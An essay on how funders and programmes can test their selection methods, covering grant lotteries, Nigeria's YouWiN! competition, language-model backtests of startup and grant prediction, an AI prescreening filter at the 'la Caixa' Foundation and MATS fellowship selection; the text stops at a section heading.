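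A funder that only runs a lottery among near-equal proposals learns how much difference a grant makes, but not how well reviewers tell stronger proposals from weaker ones. If the grants make no difference, the reviewers could still be excellent judges, since good researchers may find money elsewhere. Park and colleagues cite earlier studies in which applicants just below a funding cutoff later published about as much as those just above it.

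### The Volkswagen Foundation's "Experiment!" scheme

The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder independent of the carmaker, ran a scheme called "Experiment!" that allowed both comparisons. From 2013 to 2021, it gave grants of up to €120,000 for 18 months to risky ideas in the natural sciences, life sciences and engineering. Applicants wrote a short, anonymous outline. A jury chose all the winners in the first four rounds, and from 2017 a lottery chose about half of them.

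Tina Walsweer's *Give Chance a Chance* describes the first lottery round, which received 594 applications. Foundation staff cut these to 119. The jury of eight rejected 34 more and picked 17 winners, one of them through a "wild card" that let a single member overrule the others. The foundation then put all 85 remaining proposals, including the jury's 17, into a drum and drew 17. Five of those were already jury picks, so it funded 29 projects.

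The 17 proposals were drawn at random from all 85, including the jury's picks, so they represented the whole pool. Comparing them with the jury's 17 shows how much better the jury did than a lottery would have, as long as the five proposals that both methods chose count in both groups. Dropping those five from the drawn group would instead compare the jury's picks with proposals it passed over. For example, if 80% of the jury's picks and 60% of the other 68 proposals would succeed, the jury's success rate is 16 percentage points higher than a lottery's expected rate and 20 points higher than the rate among the proposals it passed over.

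Neither comparison tests the earlier steps, because the staff and the jury excluded 509 of the 594 applications before the draw, and none of those could get a grant.

### What the evaluation found

Mareike Knoke reports in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* that 60% of projects produced publications, whether the jury or the lottery had chosen them, and that the two groups did not differ in patent applications. DORA, an initiative to reform research assessment, adds in *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025) that later funding and careers were also similar. Ulrike Bischler, who ran the scheme, concluded that the foundation had gained diversity without losing quality.

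The data are too few to support that. The lottery rounds produced 117 grants, about 58 chosen each way. With groups that small, even if both had an observed rate of 60%, the true rates could differ by up to about 18 points in either direction. Mutz and colleagues had warned that 30 to 40 grants a year were probably too few for reliable statistics. They also noted that the foundation had never written down how its scheme was supposed to work or what would count as success.

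The claim about diversity rests on a comparison over time. Among grantees who answered a survey, 8 of 48 were women before 2017 (one in six) and 19 of 75 afterwards (one in four), a difference that chance could easily produce. Knoke also says that more women took part in the last rounds, which could explain some of the rise. Comparing the jury's picks with the drawn projects in the same round would have avoided this problem.

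The survey covered 123 grantees from 2013 to 2019, three-quarters of those invited. The evaluators, Röbbecke and Simon, report in *Riskante Forschung und teilrandomisierte Begutachtungsverfahren* (2023) that 85% of respondents thought lotteries gave individuals more equal chances, while 70% feared that lotteries could select weaker projects. The evaluators lacked the resources to survey rejected applicants, so the effect of the funding was never measured. In 2017 the draw funded 12 of the 68 fundable proposals that the jury had not chosen. The applicants behind the other 56, whom the foundation had on file, could have served as a comparison group.

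### Other funders' trials

Few other grant lotteries can test how well a jury chooses. New Zealand's Health Research Council, an early user of lotteries, awarded only three to eleven grants a year by lottery. The Swiss National Science Foundation has allowed lotteries in all its schemes since 2021. The Austrian Science Fund announced a programme closer to the German design, "1,000 Ideas", which would award half its grants by peer review and half by lottery, according to Times Higher Education's *German funder sees early success in grant-by-lottery trial*.

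The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, has chosen the winners of its small research grants by lottery since 2022. Reviewers decide only whether a proposal is good enough to enter the draw. In the 2025–26 round it awarded 244 grants of up to £10,000, and 19% of applicants succeeded. With about a thousand unsuccessful applicants in one round, it could measure the effect of a small grant quite precisely if it followed those who had entered the draw. It could not test whether reviewers' favourites do better, because reviewers don't rank the proposals in the draw.

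Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reported that after four rounds, many more scholars from ethnic minorities were applying and winning. The results so far don't cover what the grants achieved, which the British Academy has promised to analyse once the trial is over.

In 2024, applicants to a Volkswagen Foundation scheme for the humanities and social sciences reviewed one another's proposals while a conventional panel judged the same ones. The foundation committed to funding both groups' choices, according to *Evaluating Distributed Peer Review at the Volkswagen Foundation*. As with two screeners in hiring, this can show which group chose better but not how either compares with random selection.

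### Late papers and rare breakthroughs

Even a perfect lottery needs a good measure of success, and in research that takes a long time to get. Danthi and colleagues counted citations up to May 2014, about five years after the grants began. *NIH Funding, Research Productivity, and Scientific Impact* followed 4,451 standard grants from the year 2000 for two decades. The median grant led to 8 papers, but the mean was 12.4, because a minority of grants produced far more than the rest.

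Judging projects by papers and citations also tends to favor safe work. The Volkswagen Foundation accepted failure as a legitimate result of a risky project, but a project that failed and published nothing still counts against its group in the 60% figure. Reviewers may favor safe work too. Röbbecke and Simon cite an American study in which reviewers of medical proposals gave lower marks to more novel ideas. If a jury prefers safe projects and those projects collect citations sooner, citation counts will overstate how well the jury chooses.

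Averages can also mislead. In Park and colleagues' data, regular projects averaged 963 citations per million dollars and stimulus projects averaged 90. Almost all of that gap comes from one project with six citations and a recorded cost of one dollar, or six million citations per million dollars. The researchers avoided this problem by analysing logarithms, which shrink extreme values. But extreme values in research are often real, and funders of risky ideas care about them most.

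Suppose that 2% of all fundable proposals would lead to a breakthrough, compared with 4% of those a jury picks. The jury is then twice as good as a lottery, which is a large advantage if the goal is to fund breakthroughs. With 58 grants in each group, the jury's picks would produce about 2.3 breakthroughs on average and the lottery's 1.2. But the lottery group would still produce at least as many breakthroughs as the jury group more than a third of the time. A funder would need about 1,100 grants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At one round a year with 17 jury picks, "Experiment!" would have taken over 60 years to fund that many.

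The 2009 study had enough projects to detect a difference in rare successes, and the most-cited papers came more often from regular grants. But it defined success as reaching the top 5% of papers within a few years, which is far more common than a breakthrough.

### The arguments for lotteries and for reviewers

Supporters of partial lotteries usually accept that reviewers can recognise a bad proposal, but they criticise the final choice among good ones. Bischler says that less experienced jury members may follow senior ones instead of defending their own choice, and that reviewers see proposals from the perspective of their own discipline. Walsweer adds that a jury of about ten cannot cover every subject, so proposals from small fields sometimes found no strong advocate. Preston worries that applicants respond to rejection by making their ideas duller and safer.

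Mutz and colleagues argue more formally that a lottery makes sense when there is no good reason left to prefer one proposal to another, and when bad reasons, such as the applicant's sex or nationality, might otherwise determine the choice. Review scores are not always enough to identify these cases. A middling average can mean that every reviewer found the proposal mediocre, or that some loved it and others hated it, and only the second suggests real uncertainty.

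Defenders of peer review argue that scientific quality must decide who gets public or charitable money. At a 2022 Volkswagen Foundation conference, critics of lotteries said that there was no alternative to expert judgement and that funders would become arbitrary without it. Drawing lots also assumes that the proposals are comparable, and Mutz and colleagues doubt that a cheap theoretical project and an expensive laboratory one can fairly be entered in the same lottery. Several winners of "Experiment!" grants disliked getting no comments from the jury, since senior scientists seldom hear honest criticism of their ideas.

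The two sides disagree mainly about how well reviewers can judge the proposals that remain after they remove the weak ones. The 2009 results suggest that reviewers have some ability to judge large standard projects but perhaps little ability to judge small exploratory ones, which are what most funders that have tried lotteries used them for. Röbbecke, one of the evaluators of "Experiment!", similarly considers peer review indispensable for large grants and appointments but limited for projects that fall between disciplines.

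Supporters also say lotteries save time, but much of the saving comes from shorter applications. Röbbecke and Simon cite an estimate that Australian scientists spent 550 years of work on 3,723 proposals to one medical funder in 2012, or seven to eight weeks on each, and 21% succeeded. "Experiment!" had limited applications to three pages since 2013, four years before its first lottery.

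## Business plan competitions and AI models: testing on applicants the rule has not seen

A grant lottery can take five years or more to show whether reviewers choose well. A funder that already knows how its past applicants turned out can get an answer sooner with a backtest. The funder scores those applicants with a new selection rule, such as a formula, a computer model or a fresh panel of judges, and compares the scores with their outcomes.

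The funder has to build the rule on some applicants (the training set) and test it on others (the test set). Suppose it knows 500 facts about each of 800 past applicants and looks for the ones that correlate with success. Even if none of them matters, about 25 will appear to, because chance alone produces a statistically significant correlation about one time in 20. A rule built from those 25 facts would fit the 800 applicants well and fail on everyone else. The funder also has to leave the test set until the end. If it tries 30 rules on the test set and keeps the best, that rule's score will again be partly due to luck.

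### Choosing the test set

The test set should usually come from a later round than the training set, because the funder will use the rule on future applicants. People who apply in the same year face the same economy and often the same judges. If the funder splits one year's applicants at random, a rule can pass the test by relying on patterns that held only that year.

A random split is the right test when the funder plans to have experts score part of a round and use the rule to predict the rest. *Funding by Algorithm*, a handbook from the Research on Research Institute, describes an example from the UK, where universities receive public money partly according to expert scores of their publications. In the 2021 exercise, more than 1,000 experts scored 185,594 outputs. Researchers at the University of Wolverhampton tested whether 32 machine learning algorithms could predict the scores of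 the journal articles. In some tests they trained the algorithms on half of the articles and predicted the rest, because the funders wanted to know whether a computer could take over half of the work within a round. Only a small share of the predictions were certain enough to be trusted. The algorithms also relied partly on journal citation rates, which the funders did not want to encourage, so the researchers advised against using the algorithms in the next exercise.

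Neither kind of split supplies missing outcomes, so a backtest on accepted applicants still cannot show how rejected ones would have done. Business plan competitions mostly avoid this problem because researchers can also follow the entrepreneurs who lost.

### Nigeria's YouWiN! competition

In 2011 the Nigerian government launched YouWiN!, a competition for people aged 40 or under who wanted to start a business or expand one. *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (McKenzie, 2017) follows the first round, which drew 23,844 applications. Markers spent about ten minutes on each and chose 6,000 people for a four-day course on writing a business plan. About 4,500 then submitted full plans. Twenty judges, who did not know the applicants' names, spent 30 to 45 minutes on each plan and scored it out of 100.

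The organisers narrowed the field to 2,400 semi-finalists and gave 480 prizes to the strongest plans, nationally or within a region. They removed 79 of the remaining plans for scoring under 30 and drew 720 more winners from the rest by lottery. After replacing some disqualified winners, they had 729 lottery winners and a comparison group of 1,112 firms. Winners received about $50,000 each, in four instalments.

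The organisers disqualified 13 of the 729 firms that won the draw and gave prizes to nine of the 1,112 that lost, so the draw determined the result for about 97% of firms, compared with 51% in the South African loan experiment.

| Three years after applying | New firms | Existing firms |
|---|---|---|
| Operating without a grant | 54% | 76% |
| Operating with a grant | 91% | 95% |
| Average workers without a grant | 3.8 | 5.6 |
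| Average workers with a grant | 9.0 | 10.0 |

The researchers surveyed 87% of the winners and 80.5% of the comparison group. The effect on survival remained positive even assuming that every missing winner had closed and every missing firm in the comparison group was still open. Winners might have exaggerated their success, so interviewers also counted the workers they could see at each business. Among applicants with new firms, the winners had about three times as many workers. Five years after the firms applied, during Nigeria's worst recession in 30 years, the effects were smaller but still clear. Winners were more likely than the comparison group to be operating, by 24 percentage points among new firms and 10 points among existing firms.

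The lottery shows that the money worked, but not whether the judges could tell good firms from bad ones.

### Judges, simple models and machine learning

McKenzie and Sansone used the same round to answer that question in *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*. They had three-year outcomes for 2,128 firms, about half of them winners. The others included most of the lottery's losers and some of the 199 firms in their sample whose plans had scored too low for the semi-finals. They analysed winners and non-winners separately because the grant itself affected firms' outcomes.

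Among the non-winners, firms with higher marks were no more likely to survive and did not have more workers, sales or profits. The relationship was slightly negative for all four outcomes, though chance could explain that. Among the winners, firms with higher marks had more workers, but this link faded once the researchers adjusted for grant size, since better-scoring plans received more money.

Among the non-winners, both marks and outcomes varied enough for a relationship between them to show up. Marks ran from 2 to 73, and firms near the top for employment had 13 times as many workers as those near the bottom. It is less clear that the judges agreed with one another, and marks that depend on who gave them cannot predict much. An independent team re-marked 204 plans, and its average came within 0.4 points of the original, but two teams can give the same average while disagreeing about nearly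 every plan.

One of the ten criteria on which the judges scored each plan did better. Their mark for the owner's ability to manage was related to all four outcomes among the non-winners, even after a correction for testing several criteria, but it predicted none of them among the winners.

The researchers then built prediction models and tested them on a randomly chosen 20% of the firms in each group, which they had set aside. Two of the models used short lists of characteristics that economists thought would matter, such as age, gender, ability and type of business. Others used machine learning and could choose from 566 characteristics. The table gives the share of non-winners for which each method correctly predicted whether the firm would be operating three years later.

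| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Predict that every firm survives | 58.8% |
| Judges' marks | No better |
| Machine learning (LASSO) | 60.2% |
| Economists' first short list | 63.9% |
| Machine learning (support vector machine) | 66.2% |
| Economists' second short list | 67.1% |
| A 12-question puzzle test alone | 67.1% |

With about 210 firms in the test set, the gap between the best methods and simply assuming that every firm survives is about 17 firms. None of the methods predicted well. Machine learning also chose many of the same characteristics as the economists, which explains why it gained so little from having hundreds more characteristics to choose from.

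The puzzle test, a measure of abstract reasoning called Raven's matrices, seems to take much less effort than judging the plans, which took between 2,250 and 3,400 hours. But the applicants took the test in surveys after the organisers had chosen the winners. McKenzie and Sansone assume that each person would have scored the same at the time of application. Even if they are right, nobody had a reason to practise for the surveys. If $50,000 depended on the score, applicants would prepare and some would get help, so the score might predict less. A strict backtest uses only information that the judges could have had when they decided, collected under the conditions of the competition itself.

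An investor cares most about finding the few firms that grow fast. The test set of non-winners contained about 21 firms in the top tenth for employment or profit. Choosing 21 firms at random would have found about two of them. The 21 firms that the judges marked highest included about three, and most of the models' picks included about four, while those of the best model for employment included seven. Among non-winners, the judges' picks made twice as much profit as random picks, and the models' picks made three to four times as much. Among winners, the judges' picks made less profit than random ones. These ratios are very uncertain because a few very profitable firms can change the result when only 21 are picked.

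Because the researchers split a single round at random, their test was probably too easy. They acknowledge that the models might do worse in another competition. Among winners surveyed in 2014–15, for example, retail firms had higher sales and profits than others. By 2016 the government had restricted imports and access to foreign currency, so a rule that favoured retailers on the basis of that survey might have chosen badly.

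These findings apply only to people who reached the last stage. The ten-minute marking had removed three-quarters of the applicants, and the judges never read full plans from them. The ten-minute marks generally predicted outcomes slightly better than the judges' marks, which suggests that the longer reading added little. It may still be much easier to recognise a hopeless application than to rank the promising ones.

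### Who succeeds and who gains

The organisers had asked the judges to find the firms most likely to succeed. A government that wants to create jobs should care more about how much a firm gains from being accepted.

Different applicants suited the two goals. Existing firms were more likely to survive with or without a grant, and the organisers deliberately favoured them at each stage. Existing firms made up 15% of applications but 53% of winners. But 100 grants to existing firms led to only about 20 additional surviving firms, compared with 37 for new firms, because most existing firms would have survived anyway. The employment gains were closer, at about 440 extra workers per 100 grants to existing firms and 520 for new ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

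Only a lottery can measure these gains reliably, because nobody can see the same firm both with and without a grant. Asking the owners is of little help. McKenzie and Sansone cite a later study in which past participants could not tell how much winning had mattered to their firms.

The lottery included plans with marks from 30 up to the level that won a prize outright, so researchers could also test whether firms with higher marks gained more. During the first year, new firms with higher marks gained less, if anything. After three years, the gain did not differ significantly by mark. The judges' marks therefore did not predict which firms would do well or which would benefit.

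This second finding is less certain than the first, because differences in gain are hard to measure. The estimate of how much a grant raised the survival of new firms has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. If the researchers compared the gains of the high-scoring and low-scoring halves of the new firms, the margin would be about 9 points, so they could easily have missed a 5-point difference. The plans with the very highest marks were not in the lottery, so nobody knows how they would have done without the money.

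Applicants who are more likely to succeed can even gain less from a grant. Among non-winners, owners who did better on the ability tests were more likely to have a surviving firm. Among winners, ability made no clear difference, since nearly all of their firms survived. Suppose that 65% of high scorers' firms and 50% of low scorers' firms would survive without a grant, and that 93% of both would survive with one. The grant would then raise survival by 28 percentage points for high scorers and 43 for low scorers, so a government that gave grants to high scorers on the puzzle test would save fewer firms than one that gave them to low scorers. The comparison between winners and non-winners is only suggestive, because the winners include the 480 chosen on merit and because survival is a poor measure of how well a firm does.

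### When a model already knows the answer

The machine learning in Nigeria could use only the data the researchers gave it. A large language model is trained on a huge collection of text, which may include news of what happened to past applicants. If an investor asks such a model to judge a startup founded in 2012, it may identify the founder and draw on reports that the company was later sold for a billion dollars. Those reports would help it score well on a backtest but would not help it judge a founder nobody has heard of.

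Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this in *VCBench*. They collected profiles of 9,000 founders, mostly of American companies started between 2010 and 2018. They counted 810 founders (9%) as successes because their companies were sold or went public for more than $500 million, or raised more than that from investors. Each profile covered only the founder's education and career before starting the company. They removed names, employers, places and dates, and replaced each university with its world ranking and each job's dates with a rough length.

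They then asked two models to identify 300 of the successful founders, and also checked how much the hidden details had helped models predict success.

| | Only the founder's name hidden | All identifying details hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Founders identified by a model with web search | 77% | 15% |
| Founders identified by a model without it | 17% | 1% |
| Share of GPT-4o's picks that succeeded | 46% | 29% |
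| Share of all successful founders that o3 picked | 21% | 7% |

Hiding a founder's name was not enough to conceal their identity. In an early trial, OpenAI's o3 used web searches to identify a biotechnology founder in under two minutes from vague descriptions of two former employers.

A model can appear to judge founders well just by recognising them, because successful founders are more famous. Chen and colleagues found in small experiments that models identified unsuccessful founders about a third as often as successful ones. Suppose that, with only the names hidden, a model recognises 17% of the successful founders and 6% of the rest, and predicts success for everyone it recognises. About 22% of its picks would succeed, which is 2.4 times the average rate, even if it knew nothing else about them. If it also knew how they had fared, almost all its picks would be right.

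Some of the drop in the models' scores may come from the loss of useful evidence. An investor would want to know which company a founder had worked for, and hiding it removes that evidence along with clues to identity. The researchers suspect that recognition accounts for most of the drop, but they can't separate the two effects. The score a model would get without recognizing anyone therefore probably lies between its scores with the details hidden and with them shown.

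The models did well even with the details hidden. Of the founders GPT-4o picked, 29% succeeded, about 3.2 times the average rate. The researchers estimated that leading venture capital firms have a success rate 2.9 times the average in their own market, where only 1.9% of companies succeed. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest success rate, 59%, but it picked only about 40 of the 9,000 founders and missed 97% of the successes.

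The low success rate in the real market does not by itself weaken the result for GPT-4o. In the test, it picked about 4% of the unsuccessful founders and 16% of the successful ones. If those rates held among 10,000 founders of whom 190 succeed, it would pick about 31 successes and 383 failures. That means 7% of its picks would succeed, which is nearly four times the average and more than the leading firms' 5.6%.

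Other differences make the comparison with investors doubtful. Venture capital firms can choose only from companies that come to them and accept their money, while the models could pick anyone on the list. A leading firm also helps the companies it backs, so its 5.6% success rate reflects both how well it chooses and how much its support adds. The models were also partly predicting what investors would do, because a company could count as a success by raising $500 million.

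Like every backtest on accepted candidates, the test also leaves out people who were rejected. Every unsuccessful founder on the list had raised at least $100,000, so the models only had to separate successful founders from unsuccessful ones among people some investor had already chosen. It is unknown how well the models would do with the much larger number of founders whom every investor turned down.

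### Using cases from after the training data

The safest way to keep a model from recognizing cases is to test it on ones whose outcomes came after its training data ended. Chen and colleagues note that startups take 8 to 12 years to show success, so those founded in 2026 would not provide a fair test until about 2034, when today's models would no longer be in use.

It would help to use an outcome that comes sooner, such as whether a startup raises a Series A, usually its first large round of investment. *PHBench* (2026) tests how well models predict this for companies that have launched a product on the website Product Hunt. It gives Google's Gemini models 11 details of each launch, such as the product category, the quarter and the number of votes rounded to the nearest ten, and removes anything that would identify the company. Because a Series A usually comes within a few years, researchers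 could also test a model on launches that can't be in its training data.

A funder can do something similar with its own applicants. It has the model score everyone in the current round, hides the scores so they can't influence who gets the money, and decides in the usual way. Once the outcomes are known, it compares the scores with its decisions. The model can't have already seen the outcomes, because they hadn't happened when it scored the applicants. This takes little extra work, but the funder still learns only about the applicants whose outcomes it can observe.

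### Language models as grant reviewers

Funders have a growing reason to want help choosing among proposals. Applications to 12 research funders rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026), and the use of AI to write proposals is thought to be part of the cause. AI use also makes old proposals a worse guide to new ones, because a model trained on text from before 2022 learned what weak proposals looked like when people wrote them without AI.

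Most tests compare the model's scores with those of human reviewers. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) used reviews from an old funding call. The best result came from Gemma 3, a model that anyone can download, which read only titles and summaries. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.33 with the experts' scores, just over half the correlation between two reviewers' scores. This result is probably partly luck, because it was the best of several on a small sample. Sandström and Thelwall suggest that models might help to remove weak proposals or break ties.

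Human reviewers are an unreliable standard, however. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 4,000 social science proposals in which two reviewers' scores had a correlation of only 0.2. If each score mixes the proposal's quality with the reviewer's own taste, even a model that judged quality perfectly would have a correlation of only √0.2, or about 0.45, with any single reviewer. A low correlation may therefore reflect bad reviewing as much as a bad model. Even if a high correlation showed that the model could imitate the reviewers, including their mistakes, a funder would not know whether the proposals reviewers prefer lead to better research.

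### Screening proposals at the "la Caixa" Foundation

The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona went further and used models to reject proposals. Its main programme for health research in Spain and Portugal receives 500 to 700 proposals a year and funds about one in 20. About 200 reviewers score the written proposals, and around 80 applicants go on to interviews. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024), written by people who work for the foundation and its contractors, describes how they built a filter for the weakest proposals.

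The system uses three language models, of an older and smaller type than today's chatbots, trained on the full text of proposals from earlier rounds and the reviewers' scores. It flags a proposal only if all three put it in the lowest of three classes. Two people who have served on the programme's selection committees then read each flagged proposal. If either has a reasonable doubt, the proposal goes to the reviewers as usual.

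In 2022 the foundation secretly ran the filter alongside its normal process. Reviewers received every proposal regardless of the models' predictions, so the foundation could see how the flagged ones did in review. This was a proper backtest, with a later round as the test set and no results missing for proposals the filter would have rejected. The foundation has used the filter in its actual selection process since 2023. The figures for the 2025 round come from Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*.

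| Round | Proposals | Flagged by the models | Rescued by the readers | Rejected before review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (secret trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86, on paper only |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 |

The models did well in the trial. The 116 proposals they flagged included one that the foundation funded. If it funded about 30 of the 546 proposals, in line with its usual success rate, 116 chosen at random would have included about six of those.

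The human readers did less well. They rescued 30 of the flagged proposals, none of which reached the interviews, and agreed to reject the one that later won a grant. The foundation had also given them 13 proposals that no model had flagged, and had told them that the batch included a few of these. They rejected a future winner among those too. In 2023 they rescued 35 more, and one reached the interviews but did not win. These numbers are small, but nothing in them suggests that the readers were catching the models' mistakes.

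Both of the rejected winners were unlike the projects that usually succeed in the programme. Models that learn from past decisions are likely to make this kind of error, and *Funding by Algorithm* warns that they may penalise original ideas. The readers had sat on earlier committees, so they may have shared the habits that the models had learned. They also complained afterwards that they could not judge a proposal neutrally once they knew an algorithm had rejected it. The foundation replied that its readers should lean towards rescue, because sending a weak proposal to review does much less harm than losing a good one. The share of flagged proposals that readers rescue has since risen from 26% to 38%, perhaps because of this advice.

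The 2022 trial can't be repeated on later rounds, because proposals rejected before review no longer get scores. The foundation retrains its models every year and plans to count the rejected proposals as examples of the lowest class. This resembles counting every rejected loan applicant as a defaulter, which did badly in the test on Monedo's loans. If the models wrongly reject an unusual proposal one year, they will learn the next year to put similar proposals in the lowest class.

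The models also learned to predict the scores of the written reviews, which are only one stage of the foundation's selection process. In 2020, the interviews moved the 12 finalists an average of 3.8 places from their ranks after the written reviews. Random shuffling would have moved them an average of 4.0 places. The written scores were therefore almost no help in predicting which finalists would do best in the interviews. They may be much better at separating the finalists from the weakest proposals, which is all the filter has to do, but nobody has compared the results of either stage with the research that followed.

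Some readers doubted that the filter was worth the trouble and suggested a lottery among the proposals that pass the initial check. The foundation refused, partly because it considers about 30% of the proposals that reach its reviewers immature. When they wrote their paper, Carbonell Cortés and colleagues considered it a major concern that applicants rejected by the filter could not appeal.

The foundation could check the filter every year by sending a random sample of the rejected proposals to its reviewers without telling them which ones the filter had rejected. In 2025 the filter saved the reviewers from reading 76 proposals, 11% of the total. Sending them 25 of the 76 would give up a third of that saving. The reviews would show roughly how many of the rejected proposals belonged in the lowest class, and would give the models real scores to learn from. They would probably not show how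 many winners the filter rejects, since even 25 average proposals would contain only one or two winners.

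## AI safety fellowships: what a small programme can learn

The foundation in Barcelona can test its selection process on hundreds of proposals a year, but most AI safety fellowships have only a few dozen fellows at a time to learn from. These fellowships train people for a few months in research on preventing harm from advanced AI. One of the best known, MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort, and it made about 120 offers.

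A website dated 10 May 2026 contains 31 analyses of how MATS chose its fellows. The site names no author, but the most likely publisher is MATS (2026). The analysts had applicants' test scores and mentors' ratings, which outsiders would not normally see, and they wrote to guide selection for the autumn 2026 cohort. They describe a programme of about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, which matches MATS's *Summer 2026* page. Their notes mention a file called CLAUDE.md, the usual name for the instructions that Anthropic's coding assistant reads, so an AI system probably did much of the work. Two pages give different sample sizes for the same calculation, 37 and 57 fellows. The site is best read as an internal working document.

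In summer 2026, MATS used a language model to remove clearly unsuitable applicants. Language models then graded the others on research, technical and soft skills, and MATS combined the grades into a composite score. The top 600 or so went to the mentors, who ranked the people they wanted. About 63 of those ranked too low for an offer went on a waiting list. In earlier cohorts, the mentors had done most of the reviewing.

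### A coding test that predicted admission only

Applicants to MATS's seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts took the same coding test, marked out of 600. A randomly chosen accepted applicant outscored a randomly chosen rejected one 70% to 78% of the time, depending on the cohort. But MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 between test scores and mentors' later ratings of 57, 70 and 71 fellows. It concludes that the test does not predict performance and advises MATS to drop it or give it less weight.

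Together, the three cohorts give a correlation of about −0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.23 to 0.05. Ordinary range restriction cannot be hiding a good test, because the standard correction roughly multiplies the correlation, and doubling even the top of the interval gives only 0.1. Compensatory selection, in which low scorers get in on other strengths, could be hiding one. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025), an applicant, mentions people who got in with 480 or 500, while most of those with a perfect 600 did not.

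A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose mentors admit the top tenth of applicants based on the coding score and their other information about each applicant, and that the two are unrelated. If the coding score gets half as much weight as the other information, it predicts admission as well as it did in practice. Suppose also that the other information has a validity of 0.4.

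| Validity of the coding test among all applicants | Correlation among those admitted |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.15 |
| 0.1 | −0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.14 |

The observed −0.09 falls between the top two rows. The data are consistent with a worthless test and, barely, with a validity of 0.2, which would justify exactly the weight the test has in this example. They are not consistent with a validity of 0.3. The results are therefore decent evidence that the test is not a strong predictor, but only weak evidence that it is useless.

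Anthropic and OpenAI run one of the mentor groups together and set applicants a five-hour research engineering task. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports that, among the 87 people who completed the task, results had a correlation of 0.05 with the composite score and 0.15 with the coding test. The analysts attributed their own composite's low correlation partly to severe range restriction, since all 87 had already passed several screens. They did not allow for range restriction when they recommended dropping the coding test.

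### How much the applications explained

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines the coding test with education and, for the later two cohorts, reviewers' scores. Together, these explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three cohorts. The analysts summarise this as less than 25%, but two of the three figures are higher.

Those figures are also too high, because a formula fitted to about 60 people explains some of the variation even when its inputs are worthless. Seven random numbers would explain about 11% of the variation in the eighth cohort and 13% in the ninth. The usual adjustment for this lowers the three figures to about 2%, 26% and 15%. The analysts did not test a formula from one cohort on the next.

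They conclude that selecting people from applications is fundamentally noisy. That may be true, but these figures cover only the fellows who got in, so range restriction may have lowered them.

The ratings are also a weak measure of the fellows. Mentors scored each fellow on four qualities, but MATS found that a single overall impression accounted for 60% to 70% of the variation. The average rating was between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in every cohort, and the analysts infer that changes to selection have not visibly improved the fellows. But if mentors grade fellows against their own expectations, the average would stay much the same even if the fellows were getting better.

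### Applicants who got through by exception

The summer 2026 process let some applicants reach the mentors without clearing the composite score in the normal way, including 14 with coding scores in the top tenth. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* compares these 14 with the 14 lowest scorers among the applicants who advanced normally. Mentors ranked five of the exceptions and none of the lowest scorers, and the paper concludes that the exceptions added clear value.

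The comparison does not hold up. The 14 low scorers' records were probably faulty, since their composite scores averaged 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 4, far below even the 1.78 of the applicants the composite had turned down. The exceptions averaged 2.55, slightly above the 2.46 of everyone in the main research track who reached the mentors. It is fairer to compare them with that whole group of 791 people, of whom 19% were ranked. At that rate, five or more out of 14 would be ranked by luck about one time in ten.

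Another 14 applicants had trained with Neel Nanda, a mentor who runs a separate selection process. They had not passed the composite stage, yet mentors ranked eight of them. The analysts say the composite correctly identified these people as below the bar, because their scores were low. This assumes the composite is right, which is what is in question.

None of these exceptions was a random acceptance, because someone chose each one for a reason. The outcome also shows only whether a mentor wanted the applicant, not how well the applicant would have done.

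MATS could test its composite the way an employer can test a résumé screen. In the main track, MATS rejected 892 people who fell short on the composite and had no other way through, and almost none of them got any attention from a mentor. MATS could pick 60 of them at random and add them to the mentors' pile without saying which ones they were, which would make the pile only about 8% longer. If the mentors wanted none of the 60, they would probably want less than 5% of the whole group, or fewer than 45 of the 892.

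### Student groups that checked their own scores

Yale's effective altruism group ran a selective discussion course, interviewing 22 to 40 applicants a term and accepting about 15. Its organisers noticed that some people they had barely accepted became very active members, so they compared interview scores with later involvement, which ranged from dropping out to becoming the group's president. The correlations over four terms were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07.

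The organisers decided that their scoring had not helped, and later admitted everyone they interviewed. But each term's correlation came from 17 people at most, and combining the four terms gives an interval of roughly −0.35 to 0.3. The correlations are also affected by range restriction, though not by compensatory selection, because the total score itself decided who got in. After correcting for range restriction, a correlation of 0.3 among those accepted would be 0.4 or 0.5 among everyone interviewed, which would be excellent for an interview. The Yale results are compatible with an interview that good, but also with a worthless one.

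The organisers' better argument for admitting everyone was that interviews had taken a lot of their time and shown no benefit in two years. Admitting everyone also let them see the outcomes of people they would once have rejected.

A sister group at the London School of Economics ran the same kind of check on one term's course and found a moderate correlation, about 0.6, between application scores and a combined measure of involvement and contribution to discussions. The correlation was not statistically significant at the usual level. It would have been with a dozen fellows, so the course probably had only about ten.

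When the organisers used a formula to find the best weights for the interview and five written criteria, the share of variation explained rose from 35% to 69%. With only ten people, six random numbers for each person would explain about 67% on average. The facilitators who ran the group interviews probably also judged the discussions, so the same person's opinion may have affected both the interview score and the outcome. When involvement was the only outcome, the total score did not predict it, as at Yale.

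### The camp that chose the people it most wanted

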